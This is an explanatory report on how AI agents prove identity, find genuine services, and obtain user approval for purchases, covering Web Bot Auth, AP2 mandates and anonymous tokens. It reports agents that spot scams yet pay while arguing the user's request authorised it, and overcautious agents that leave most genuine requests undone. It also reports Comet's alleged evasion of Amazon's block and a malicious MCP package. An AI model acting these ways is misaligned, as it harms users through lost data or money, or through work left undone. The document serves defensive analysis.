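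Logging is even less standardised. If Ana disputes a booking, four companies may each hold part of the record, and no standard ensures that their entries share a format or refer to each other. *AI Identity* cites an industry survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into how their agents communicate with one another.

In November 2026 the IETF scheduled a session in San Francisco, called AUDIT, on making such delegation traceable. It was a preliminary meeting that could lead to a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions, and its longest item was a half-hour discussion of what a group should cover.

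## How does an agent know that the service it reaches is genuine?

Before Ana's assistant sends a password or card number to a service, it has to check that the server holds the name the assistant asked for, and that this name is the one Ana meant. TLS can prove the first, but it carries no information about which service Ana meant.

Suppose the assistant uses a search engine to find the airline and follows a link to airline-tickets.example, which a fraudster registered yesterday. The fraudster can get a valid certificate for that domain, and the certificate will match the address in the link because the fraudster chose both.

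*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a real case in which the top sponsored Google result for a television on wheels led to a page that redirected, after about a second, to a shop on a different domain. The shop used the name and branding of the supermarket chain ALDI, but ALDI's Australian site is aldi.com.au, and ALDI sold no such television. Lists of known bad sites catch only some of these fake sites. *ScamWorld* cites a measurement that Google Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing sites and takes an average of 4.5 days to do so.

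### How agents find tools and other agents

Ana may know her airline's address from years of use, but an agent often gets an address from a search result, an email or a directory. It therefore matters who checked the address and what they checked.

| Source of the address | Who vouches | What they vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name | A certificate authority | The server's key belongs to whoever controls the domain |
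| The MCP Registry | The registry | The publisher controls the account or domain in the tool's name |
| A signed Agent Card | The holder of the signing key | Nobody has altered the description since the holder signed it |
| An agent name service | A registration authority and a public log | The domain's owner declared this version at this time |

The MCP Registry is the official public list of MCP servers. Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft back it, and it is still in preview, according to Model Context Protocol. If the airline wants to list a server as `com.airline/booking`, it has to prove that it controls airline.com:

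1. The airline generates a key pair and publishes the public key in its DNS records or in a file at a fixed address on its site.
2. Its publishing tool signs a timestamp with the private key.
3. The registry fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A developer without a domain can log in through GitHub and publish under a name such as `io.github.alice/weather-server`. If the name belongs to an organisation on GitHub, the Model Context Protocol registry now lets only the organisation's owners publish under it, because any ordinary member could otherwise overwrite its entries. These rules don't stop a fraudster from listing a server as `example.airline-tickets/booking`, and the registry doesn't check the server's code.

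Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks, uses a file called an Agent Card. A service publishes the card at a fixed address on its domain, and the card names the agent, lists its skills and gives the addresses to call. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, warns that someone who replaces the card can redirect calls to another host or drop a login requirement. A signature on the card prevents this. The client rewrites the card in a standard layout, with its fields in a fixed order, so that the same content always gives the same digest, and then checks the signature.

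Signing the card is optional, and a valid signature means little unless the client already knows whose key to expect. The card can state where to download the key, so a forger can sign a false card and point to their own key. Zeph, an open-source agent program, therefore ignores that address and accepts only keys that its operator has entered in advance. This works between business partners, but an assistant that has never dealt with the airline does not have its key. Lumar's *A2A agent card* reports that Microsoft, AWS and Google support the cards in their agent platforms, but does not name anyone who publishes one on the open web.

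Proposed agent name services would add a record of versions. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Narajala, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a registration authority checks that the applicant controls a domain, using the same kind of automated test as Let's Encrypt. The agent then gets an ordinary server certificate and a second certificate containing a name with a version number, in the form `ans://v{version}.{agentHost}`. An append-only log records each registration and change. Clients can check the certificates alone, the certificates and matching DNS records, or the certificates, DNS records and log.

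GoDaddy has built a registry of this kind, in which even a minor new version needs a new name and the registry revokes the old certificate at once. But somebody has to declare the new version, and according to the IETF draft, a supplier could quietly update its model after a security audit. The log can't detect such a change, but it would help an investigator show that the supplier's declaration was false.

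### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 a tool with a plausible name became malicious after it was published. Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses' software, had an MCP server on the code-hosting site GitHub but not on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. A developer with the username phanpak copied Postmark's code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp".

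The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17 according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server. Koi Security, which found the line, reported the package to npm. The developer deleted the package, but this did not affect copies already installed.

Estimates of the damage rely on guesswork. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. But Paubox puts total downloads before the removal at 1,643. Koi also says developers had come to rely on the tool every day, whereas ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15. If that is right, the 15 harmless versions covered only two days.

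TLS could not have caught this, because users downloaded the package from the real npm and the package sent their mail through the real Postmark. A developer's signature would have been valid on both the harmless and the malicious versions. A log of versions would have shown that 1.0.16 existed, but not what the new line did.

Proof of name ownership would have helped users who checked for it. In the MCP Registry, phanpak could have published under `io.github.phanpak` but not under `com.postmarkapp`. A user would still have had to notice the difference or use software that accepted only Postmark's domain. Checking Postmark's documentation would also have worked, and Postmark now tells customers to use only packages listed there.

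Pinning the version would have protected people who already had an earlier one, until they chose to upgrade, but not those who first installed 1.0.16. Koi caught the package because its software checks for changes in behavior between versions. A mail gateway could also have held back each message, regardless of who wrote the tool, by comparing its recipients with the ones the user had approved.

### Tests on fraudulent sites

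If names and certificates don't show whether a site is genuine, the agent has to judge the site itself. In an early demonstration in August 2025, the security company Guardio showed that AI browsers would click and pay on scam sites (Doyle, *Scamlexity*, 2025). Larger experiments followed in 2026. Roy, Halder and colleagues gave agents a user's personal details and sent them to scam sites the researchers had built (*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, 2026). Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues asked agents to log in to fictional services at genuine or false addresses (*CredLeakBench*, 2026). Wu and colleagues rebuilt reported scam sites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them.

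| Study | Models | Trials | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | About 7,500 sessions, on 91 scam sites and 10 harmless ones | Without safety advice, agents gave away critical data in 54.5% to 93.1% of sessions |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Seven, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8 | 512 login requests per model, half of them phishing, run three times | Agents leaked data in 19.9% to 76.7% of phishing cases |
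| Wu and colleagues | Six, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2,262 attempts on 363 scam sites | Agents paid or took another harmful final step in 11% to 35% of attempts |

These tests mostly used small or cheap models, so the best current agents may do better. The rates also measure different things. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best result in Wu and colleagues' test, at 11%, but leaked data in half of Ahmed and colleagues' phishing cases. Site design probably explains much of the difference. Each site in Wu and colleagues' test displayed a warning sign, such as a fee to withdraw a prize, before the final step. Most of Ahmed and colleagues' false login pages differed from the genuine ones only in the address.

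Agents seem to pay much more attention to a page's content than to its address. Hiding the address barely changed the results on Wu and colleagues' sites, and only 3.2% of the agents' warnings cited the address alone. Ahmed and colleagues varied the address systematically. Their leak rates for four of the models, averaged over several levels of safety advice, were:

| Trick | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
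|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-letter misspelling | 6% | 9% | 19% | 44% |
| Look-alike character | 0% | 16% | 22% | 44% |
| Service's name placed under another domain | 9% | 22% | 28% | 41% |
| Right name, wrong ending (such as .net for .com) | 34% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Right name, no encryption | 88% | 91% | 94% | 88% |

Giving the agent the official domain and telling it to compare that with the site's domain cut GPT-5 mini's leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4% and Sonnet 5's from 31.2% to 12.5%. One in eight phishing cases used the correct domain without encryption, so Sonnet 5's remaining leaks are about what one would expect if it compared domains perfectly but ignored missing encryption.

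Noticing a scam doesn't reliably stop an agent either. In Roy and colleagues' study, agents told to reflect before submitting anything still gave away critical data in 35.9% of the sessions in which they had called the site suspicious. In Wu and colleagues' test, agents named a specific risk before 45% of their harmful final steps. They often argued that the user's request authorized the payment, and some treated a spending limit as approval of unexpected fees. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models recognised 97% of the scam sites. Adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request lowered the rate of harmful steps by 24 percentage points and the rate of completed errands on legitimate sites by 3 points.

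More cautious agents can fail to carry out genuine requests. When Opus 4.8 monitored an inbox without being told to log in anywhere, it leaked data in only 1.8% of phishing cases but left 88.3% of genuine requests undone. Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether an agent could ignore a false link about a real bill and log in at the correct address, which was in its records. The best model, GPT-5 mini, did so in 27.7% of cases, and Opus 4.8 never did.

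### Passkeys and password managers

People are also bad at reading addresses, and passkeys protect them by leaving the check to software. A passkey is a key pair that the user's device creates for one site. At login, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address it is actually connected to, and the device signs both with the key for that site. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) attributes passkeys' resistance to phishing to the fact that the browser, rather than the user, supplies the address. Ana's device would find no key to sign with at airline-tickets.example, however convincing the page looked.

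A password manager offers a weaker form of the same protection. It fills in a password only on a site that matches the saved entry, but the user can still copy the password and paste it into a fake page. The match also may not be exact. By default, 1Password will suggest a login saved for auth.example.com at support.example.com and other subdomains, so an attacker who took over one neglected subdomain could collect that login.

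Both methods depend on the first visit being to the genuine site. If Ana opens her account at a fraudster's site, her device will create a passkey for that site.

### Keeping credentials in a separate broker

An agent can have the same protection if a broker, the program that keeps its credentials from the model, also decides where to use them. The model can ask the broker to log in, but it can't choose the address that the broker checks. Ordinary software does the checking, so a persuasive page can't influence the result. The broker can also refuse unencrypted connections, which nearly every model in Ahmed and colleagues' test overlooked. Roy and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that the check has to intercept the submission, outside the agent's reasoning.

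Some products already work this way. In Chrome, the agent's model has no direct access to stored passwords, and the user must confirm before the browser signs in with Google's password manager, according to Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025). Chrome also limits each task to relevant sites, chosen by a component that never reads web content. 1Password offers early access to a similar arrangement for agents in Browserbase's hosted browsers. The agent requests a login, Ana approves it on her own computer, and an extension in the remote browser fills in the form.

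For API keys, the broker can be a small proxy beside the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one for a healthcare company. The agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request, but only to destinations on a list. Someone who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't steal the key. *CapSeal*, a prototype by Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), also restricts the form of each request, so the agent holds permission for a narrow action instead of a general credential.

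Ganesan's design comes closest to a passkey for agents, though nobody has fully built it yet:

1. A protected program on the user's machine creates a separate key for each service and keeps it in secure hardware.
2. The user signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. It lists the services and actions the agent may use, those that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
3. When the agent wants to act, the software that runs it reads the service's address from the live TLS connection.
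4. The protected program checks the mandate and signs the address, the service's challenge and the requested action.
5. The service checks the signature and returns a short-lived DPoP token.

If a false email sends the agent to a look-alike site, the agent has no key for that address. Any signature the site collects is also useless elsewhere, because it covers the look-alike site's address and a challenge that works only once.

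*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that any credible defense must combine a broker with independent authorization, because hostile text can still make an agent misuse a service that its mandate allows.

Brokers also help least at a shop the user has never visited, because they have no saved address to check the site against. The false ALDI shop needed only a card payment, not a login. On Wu and colleagues' sites, agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, compared with 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

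## How can a website tell which agent is calling, and should it have to be told?

Most visits to a website involve no login. Customers, their assistants, search engines and rivals that copy prices can all open an airline's fare pages without presenting a token. The airline's staff may still want to know which program is calling, so that they can limit how often it calls, give it a simpler page or block it. Workload credentials can identify the program between partners, but a public website has no prior arrangement with most of its visitors.

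### User-agent strings, address ranges and reverse DNS

The oldest signal is the user-agent string, a header meant to name the program making the request. Any program can put any name there, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that even honest agents have a reason to send a misleading one. An agent that operates a Chromium browser may need to send Chromium's string so that pages display properly, even if its operator wants the site to recognise it.

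Some operators also publish the network addresses that their programs use. An address is harder to fake than a header because the site's reply goes to it. But it identifies a network, and the operator may be renting the address from a cloud provider that could later assign it to another customer. A company can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

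With reverse DNS, the site looks up the name listed for an address, then checks that the name leads back to the same address. The second check is needed because whoever controls an address can put any name in its reverse record. This method works for a company with its own network. Google, for example, publishes the name patterns its fetchers use. For an agent on rented machines, the lookup returns the cloud provider's name, and for an agent on Ana's laptop, it returns her home internet provider's.

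### A signed request

Web Bot Auth, which Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google describe in their draft, replaces these clues with a signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard for signing selected parts of a web request. Suppose Ana's assistant looks up fares to Lisbon. Its request could look like this, with line breaks added and the long values shortened:

```
GET /fares?to=LIS HTTP/1.1
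Host: airline.com
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796644800; expires=1796644860;
    keyid="q7Xd..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Mk4v...:
```

The Signature-Agent header gives the address where the assistant's operator publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists the signed parts, the times of creation and expiry (here a minute apart), a digest of the public key, and a tag that marks the signature as made for this purpose. The last header contains the signature itself. To produce it, the assistant writes out the listed parts in order and signs the result:

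```
"@method": GET
"@authority": airline.com
"@path": /fares
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://assistant.example"
"@signature-params": (the list and values from Signature-Input)
```

The draft requires only some of these parts. Each omission gives more freedom to someone who copies the request:

| Part of the request | Must the agent sign it? | What a copier could do if the agent left it out |
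|---|---|---|
| The site's name, alone or within the full address | Yes | Send the request to another site |
| The Signature-Agent entry | Yes | Point to a different key directory |
| The method | No | Turn a page request into an order |
| The path | No | Fetch other pages |
| The part after the question mark | No | Search for another city |
| The body | No | Change the contents of an order |

The request above leaves the destination unsigned, so anyone who copies the request could change the destination to Rome and look up those fares until the minute is up. Meunier and Major make signing the body optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and an agent would have to hold a whole upload in memory to compute its digest. An agent that places orders should sign the body.

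### The key directory

The operator publishes its public keys in a file at a fixed path on its domain, under `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. When the airline's server, or a proxy in front of it, receives the request, it does the following:

1. It reads the three headers and looks for a signature with the right tag.
2. It checks whether it already holds a key with this digest from assistant.example. If not, it downloads the directory over HTTPS and refuses to follow redirects.
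3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against the key.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.
5. It records the directory's address as the caller's identity and applies whatever rule the airline has for that address.

Step 2 has to look up the address and the key together. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key at fraud.example and calls the airline once, so its server stores the key. The fraudster then signs a second request with the same key but writes assistant.example in the header. A server that searches its stored keys by digest alone would find the key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the assistant's company. The company could not stop this by changing its own keys, because the server would never download its directory.

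The operator is identified by its address, so it can replace its keys without losing its standing at the airline. It publishes the new key beside the old one for a while, then removes the old one. If the directory is temporarily unreachable, the server should keep using its stored keys. Otherwise, an outage at one company would prevent every website from recognizing that company's agents.

### What a valid signature leaves open

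A valid signature proves that whoever signed the listed parts of the request holds the private key for a public key published at assistant.example. The airline can attribute the request to a company only if it already knows which company controls that domain. According to Meunier and Major, the signature doesn't show whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. It also doesn't identify Ana, so a booking on her account still needs an access token.

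Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that an identity layer shows a site who is calling but not whether to let them in. One operator's key may cover a million users, including Ana along with a journalist and someone copying the airline's entire price list. An agent can also sign a header stating its purpose, but the signature proves only that the agent made the statement.

The objection is right, but a site can observe only behavior, such as ten thousand fare searches without a booking, and not intent. It also needs some identity to connect that behavior across visits. Signatures don't help much with blocking bad operators, because an operator with a bad reputation can switch to a new domain, which the protocol isn't designed to prevent. They are more useful for giving extra access to domains that have behaved well for years.

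### Copied requests and stolen keys

TLS hides signed requests from the network, so mostly the people who run the proxies and logs along the way can copy them. If a signature covers only the site's name, someone who copies it can use it for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The airline can ask for a one-time number in each signature, but its servers would then have to share a record of those numbers, as with DPoP proofs. *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal blog, reports that Cloudflare's verifier ignores such numbers and that Cloudflare recommends a lifetime of about a minute.

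In a message to the IETF's HTTP group, Patton (2025) of Cloudflare worried that these signatures may not be secure enough for this use. Patton and a colleague, Jonathan Hoyland, proposed tying each signature to the TLS connection that carries it. A copied signature would then fail on any other connection. But as with mutual TLS, a proxy could not pass the proof on to the website behind it.

The draft defines no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator removes the key from its directory and waits for every site to download the directory again. If the directory allows sites to store it for a day, as in the draft's example, the thief can pass as the operator for up to a day after the removal. Sites treat the thief like the operator's agents, with benefits such as higher limits, but the thief gets no access to Ana's accounts.

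### Who signs now

An IETF working group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026, and it may still change. The group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI already signs its agents' traffic, Amazon's platform for hosting agents signs by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai verify signatures for the sites they serve, but Lumar calls the protocol niche on the open web. Visa uses signed requests of this kind for shopping agents.

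Google signs some of the requests from its Google-Agent, under the address agent.bot.goog. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings as well. While agents are still adopting signatures, an unsigned request is not evidence of bad faith. Meunier and Major write that a site can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, including whether it is a program or a person.

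### Amazon v. Perplexity

Signing is voluntary, so Web Bot Auth can't expose an agent that presents itself as a person. Amazon has gone to court over one such agent, the assistant in the Comet browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, which can shop in a user's Amazon account. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

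Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, says that Amazon requires all AI agents to act transparently in its store and had told Perplexity that Comet was not permitted there. It alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome, Customer Experience Dive reported. Amazon considers this trespass, even if it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

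Perplexity answered that people have a right to an assistant. It argued on appeal that an agent shopping on a user's instructions acts no differently from a person with a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It also argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, were among those who filed a brief supporting Perplexity.

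The courts have ruled on who accesses a computer without authorization, a narrower question than disclosure. Amazon relied on two laws that cover such access, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to temporarily stop the agent's purchases on Amazon. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on August 4. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Under this reasoning, the user accesses Amazon and Perplexity does not. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges.

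The appeals court said that it was not creating a general legal regime for AI agents, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. No court has yet decided whether a user's agent must announce itself.

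The ruling may not help agents that run in a company's own data centre, because the appeals court stressed that the user's browser contacts Amazon. If the company's machines contact Amazon instead, it is harder to argue that only the user is doing so. Eric Goldman, who runs the law blog on which McCarthy wrote, expects courts to examine more closely what the makers of agents do for their users. He thinks that at some point, not yet defined, the maker becomes the legally relevant actor.

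### Should an agent have to announce itself?

Amazon also began blocking Meta's Muse on September 20. Amazon says the agent does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said that passwords are kept in secure storage and that the assistant can't see them. Constantin reports that an Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, saying they should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

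The comparison suits a company that takes orders from many customers on its own machines, while Perplexity's comparison with a browser suits a program on the customer's own computer. Comet partly fits both descriptions. It runs on the customer's computer, but Perplexity's servers work out what it does next, and an ordinary browser maker's servers do not do this.

Amazon has a good accountability argument for requiring agents to identify themselves. If an agent orders the wrong item in a customer's name, a shop that sees only the customer can't tell whether the customer changed their mind or the software made a mistake. But Perplexity's worry about competition is also reasonable, whatever Amazon's motives are, because once agents must identify themselves, a shop can refuse them all, including those that would show its customers a cheaper product elsewhere.

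Google's agent identifies itself in the user-agent string but ignores robots.txt, the file in which a site asks automated programs to stay away from certain pages. Google's reasoning, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*, is that the agent acts for a user, and browsers don't check that file either. A site that wants to keep the agent out has to block it on the server. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude-User, follows robots.txt.

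How much a site needs to be told also depends on what it wants to do, as Flanagan argues. Sometimes it may not need to identify the agent at all:

| The site's aim | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Limit the load on its servers | That no single user exceeds a quota |
| Offer a faster way to search | That the caller is a program |
| Give known assistants extra access | Which operator is calling |
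| Settle a disputed purchase | The operator, the running copy and the user |
| Keep shoppers in front of its ads | That the caller is a program, which the shopper may prefer to hide |

### Who decides which agents get in

A general duty to sign could also give power to the companies that check signatures. Cloudflare co-wrote the draft and verifies signatures for the sites that use its services. It added Web Bot Auth to its programme for verified bots on July 1, 2025. According to Crawlbase (2026), Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on the same day and opened a trial in which sites could charge them. Crawlbase expects the web to split into a signed lane and an unsigned one. It sells web-scraping services, so it has an interest in the unsigned lane, but the timing is still a fair reason for concern.

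Under the protocol, anyone with a domain can publish a key directory, and any site can check signatures, without going through Cloudflare or any other gatekeeper. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes lists of signing agents that give the addresses of their key directories. The lists don't contain the keys, so a site still fetches each key from the agent's own domain. A list's publisher can leave an agent out but can't sign in its name, and a site can combine several lists or ignore them all.

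Open directories only partly answer the objection, because a site that can check signatures itself may still let its provider decide which agents to admit. If a few large providers treat unlisted agents as suspicious by default, a student's home-made assistant will be blocked from much of the web even if its signature is valid. Those providers are also the closest equivalent to the browser makers who pushed websites to adopt encryption, so the same concentration that makes exclusion more harmful would also speed up adoption.

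### Following one user from site to site

Signatures can also reveal something about the user. If a million people use the assistant, the airline learns from its key only that the user is one of them. But in one of the draft's examples, the agent of a user named Alice signs as agent.alice.example. Every site the agent visits would receive that same address, so any two sites could combine their records of Alice. Meunier and Major warn against keys that belong to one person and suggest keys for a company or a role instead.

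Flanagan points out that an agent's traffic can reveal more than ordinary browsing. A visit to an airline's website shows an interest in flying, while an instruction to an agent might show that somebody needs a cheap flight, has a medical condition and is going to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. Someone with a disability may need an agent to use websites, so even revealing that the visitor is an agent can be sensitive.

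A shared key protects Ana's privacy, but if another user of the same assistant overloads the fare pages, the airline can only slow down all of the operator's traffic, including Ana's. To limit users separately while keeping them private, the airline needs proof that each caller is within a quota, without an identifier that other sites would recognise.

### A token that its issuer can't trace

Anonymous credentials provide this kind of proof, though Web Bot Auth does not cover them. One established method uses blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1982. Apple's devices have used tokens of this type since 2022 to let their owners skip the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots.

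Suppose the maker of Ana's phone issues each customer 50 tokens a day, and the airline accepts one token per fare search. The issuer has an RSA key with a public part, N and e, and a private part, d. Raising any number x to the power e and then raising the result to the power d gives x again, when each result is reduced to its remainder after division by N.

1. The assistant, running on Ana's phone, picks a long random number t and computes its digest m.
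2. It picks another random number r and sends the issuer m′ = m × r^e mod N.
3. The issuer checks that Ana has tokens left today and signs what it received: s′ = (m′)^d mod N. Because (r^e)^d = r, this equals m^d × r mod N.
4. The assistant divides by r and keeps s = m^d mod N, which is an ordinary signature on m.
5. At the airline, the assistant presents t and s. The airline computes m from t, checks that s^e mod N equals m, and checks that nobody has used t before.

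As an example with tiny numbers, suppose N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2. The assistant computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends 40 mod 33, which is 7. The issuer returns 7⁷ mod 33 = 28. The assistant divides by 2 and gets 14. The airline computes 14³ mod 33 and gets 5, which matches m.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the airline has seen 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they can't tell which request produced which token, because exactly one value of r would connect any request the issuer signed to any token the airline received. Each token is therefore equally likely to have come from any of the issuer's customers. More computing power doesn't change this. Someone who factored N in ten years could forge tokens but still couldn't trace the old ones.

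The timing can still identify Ana if her phone fetches a token and uses it a second later, so the phone should fetch tokens in batches. An issuer could also tell customers apart by using a different key for each one, unless phones check that everyone receives the same key. Customers can also sell unused tokens to a scraper. The airline needs Ana's name once the assistant buys a ticket, so the method protects her anonymity only while she compares fares.

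### Personhood credentials

Because the airline can't connect two tokens from the same user, it also can't ban one person who abuses its site. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues describe a credential that would make such a ban possible. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. When Ana uses hers at a site, the site learns that she is a real person and receives a pseudonym for her. She has the same pseudonym each time she returns to that site, but a different one at every other site. Sites can't link her pseudonyms, even if they cooperate with each other or with the issuer.

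One way to build this is to put a secret number in the credential and compute the pseudonym from that number and the site's name. Ana's device then proves that the number comes from a credential with a valid signature, without revealing the number. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could also use such credentials to show that an AI agent acts for a real person.

| | Operator's signature | Blind token | Personhood credential |
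|---|---|---|---|
| What the airline learns | The operator's domain | An issuer vouches for the user | A real person, under a pseudonym |
| Can it limit each user? | No | Yes, through the issuer's quota | Yes |
| Can it ban one user? | No | No | Yes |
| Can other sites link the user's visits? | Only if the key belongs to one user | No | No |

Personhood credentials shift gatekeeping to the issuers. Someone whom no issuer accepts, for example because they have no identity documents, could lose access to much of the web. Several competing issuers would reduce that risk, but a person who qualifies with five of them could hold five credentials. A person can also lend a credential to a scraper, although a ban would then apply to the lender.

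A shop that worries about overload or fake accounts could accept either kind of anonymous proof, but neither would satisfy Amazon, which wants to know which company's agent is shopping so it can decide whether to let that company in.

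## How does a shop or bank know that the user approved a purchase?

Online card payments are designed for cardholders who check out themselves. To buy a flight, Ana enters her card number and clicks "Buy", and her bank may ask her to confirm the amount in its app, a check called 3-D Secure. If she later denies making the purchase, the bank can take the money back from the airline unless the airline produces evidence that she made it, such as a login from her usual device. If the bank confirmed the purchase through 3-D Secure, it usually bears any loss from fraud.

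This evidence is ambiguous when an AI assistant makes the purchase. If the assistant pays with Ana's saved card from a data centre, the purchase looks much like one made by a thief who has her password. If it operates her browser, the airline's records will look as if she chose the flight herself. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry group behind passkeys), writes that payment systems offer only limited support for delegated authority and for evidence of what the user intended.

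The bank needs evidence that Ana authorized this amount for this payee, and the airline needs evidence that she authorized this ticket. Ana needs proof of what the airline offered her, which a recording of a TLS connection can't provide.

### What Ana and the airline sign

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to create evidence that a user approved a purchase. In April 2026, Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the alliance would take over the protocol. Version 0.2 came out at the same time.

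The protocol uses two signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate authorizes an order, and a payment mandate authorizes the payment for it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among the assistant, the airline, the airline's payment processor, a credential provider and a trusted surface. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies Ana's payment details. The trusted surface is a screen that shows Ana what she is approving, and no language model may run it.

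If Ana is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The assistant chooses the $385 flight. The airline writes out the order, including the price and terms, and signs it.
2. The assistant drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows them to Ana. She approves, for example with her fingerprint, and it signs them.
4. The assistant sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it, sometimes together with the card network, and returns a payment token for this purchase.
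5. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the airline, which compares the mandate with the order it signed.
6. The payment processor checks that the token is for this order and charges the card.
7. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same digest:

h = SHA-256(the airline's signed order)

A payment mandate for the $385 ticket therefore fails if anyone attaches it to another order. The digest also protects Ana's privacy. The card network receives the payment mandate, which names the payee, the amount and the card, but not the flight. The network can't work out the flight by testing guesses against the digest, because the digest also covers the airline's signature, which is hard to guess. In a dispute, an investigator can use the digest to match the two mandates.

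Either Ana's phone or the assistant's company can sign to show that she approved a purchase. Her bank or another issuer can put a credential on her phone, and the phone then signs with that credential's key. Or the assistant's company can show her the order on an ordinary screen in its own app and sign with the company's key. The second method is easier to set up, but if Ana claims that the assistant bought something without asking her, the main evidence against her comes from the company she is accusing.

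The sample mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* use the P-256 curve, which the NSA's December advisory put in doubt. A mandate may have to serve as proof to a bank months after the purchase, and it can't if attackers have learned to forge P-256 signatures by then.

### When Ana is asleep

If Ana wants the assistant to buy a ticket when the fare drops, there is no order for her to approve yet. She signs "open" mandates instead, which contain her limits and the assistant's public key. Once the assistant finds a flight, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. It presents both kinds, and the other parties check the order against her limits:

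| Ana's instruction | Limit in the mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| At most $400 | An amount of up to 40,000 cents | The credential provider |
| Buy it this week | A payment date from December 7 to 13 | The credential provider |
| Use one of three airlines | Lists of permitted payees and merchants | The credential provider and the airline |
| One flight to Lisbon | One item from a list of acceptable tickets | The airline |
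| Fly this week | None, so the list of tickets has to cover it | The airline |

Flights don't fit this format well because AP2's standard limit on goods lists exact products, such as a shoe in two colours. The assistant would have to list every acceptable flight before Ana signs. An airline could define a new kind of limit for destinations and dates, but any party that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as unmet. That party can then return an error that requires Ana to approve the finished order herself.

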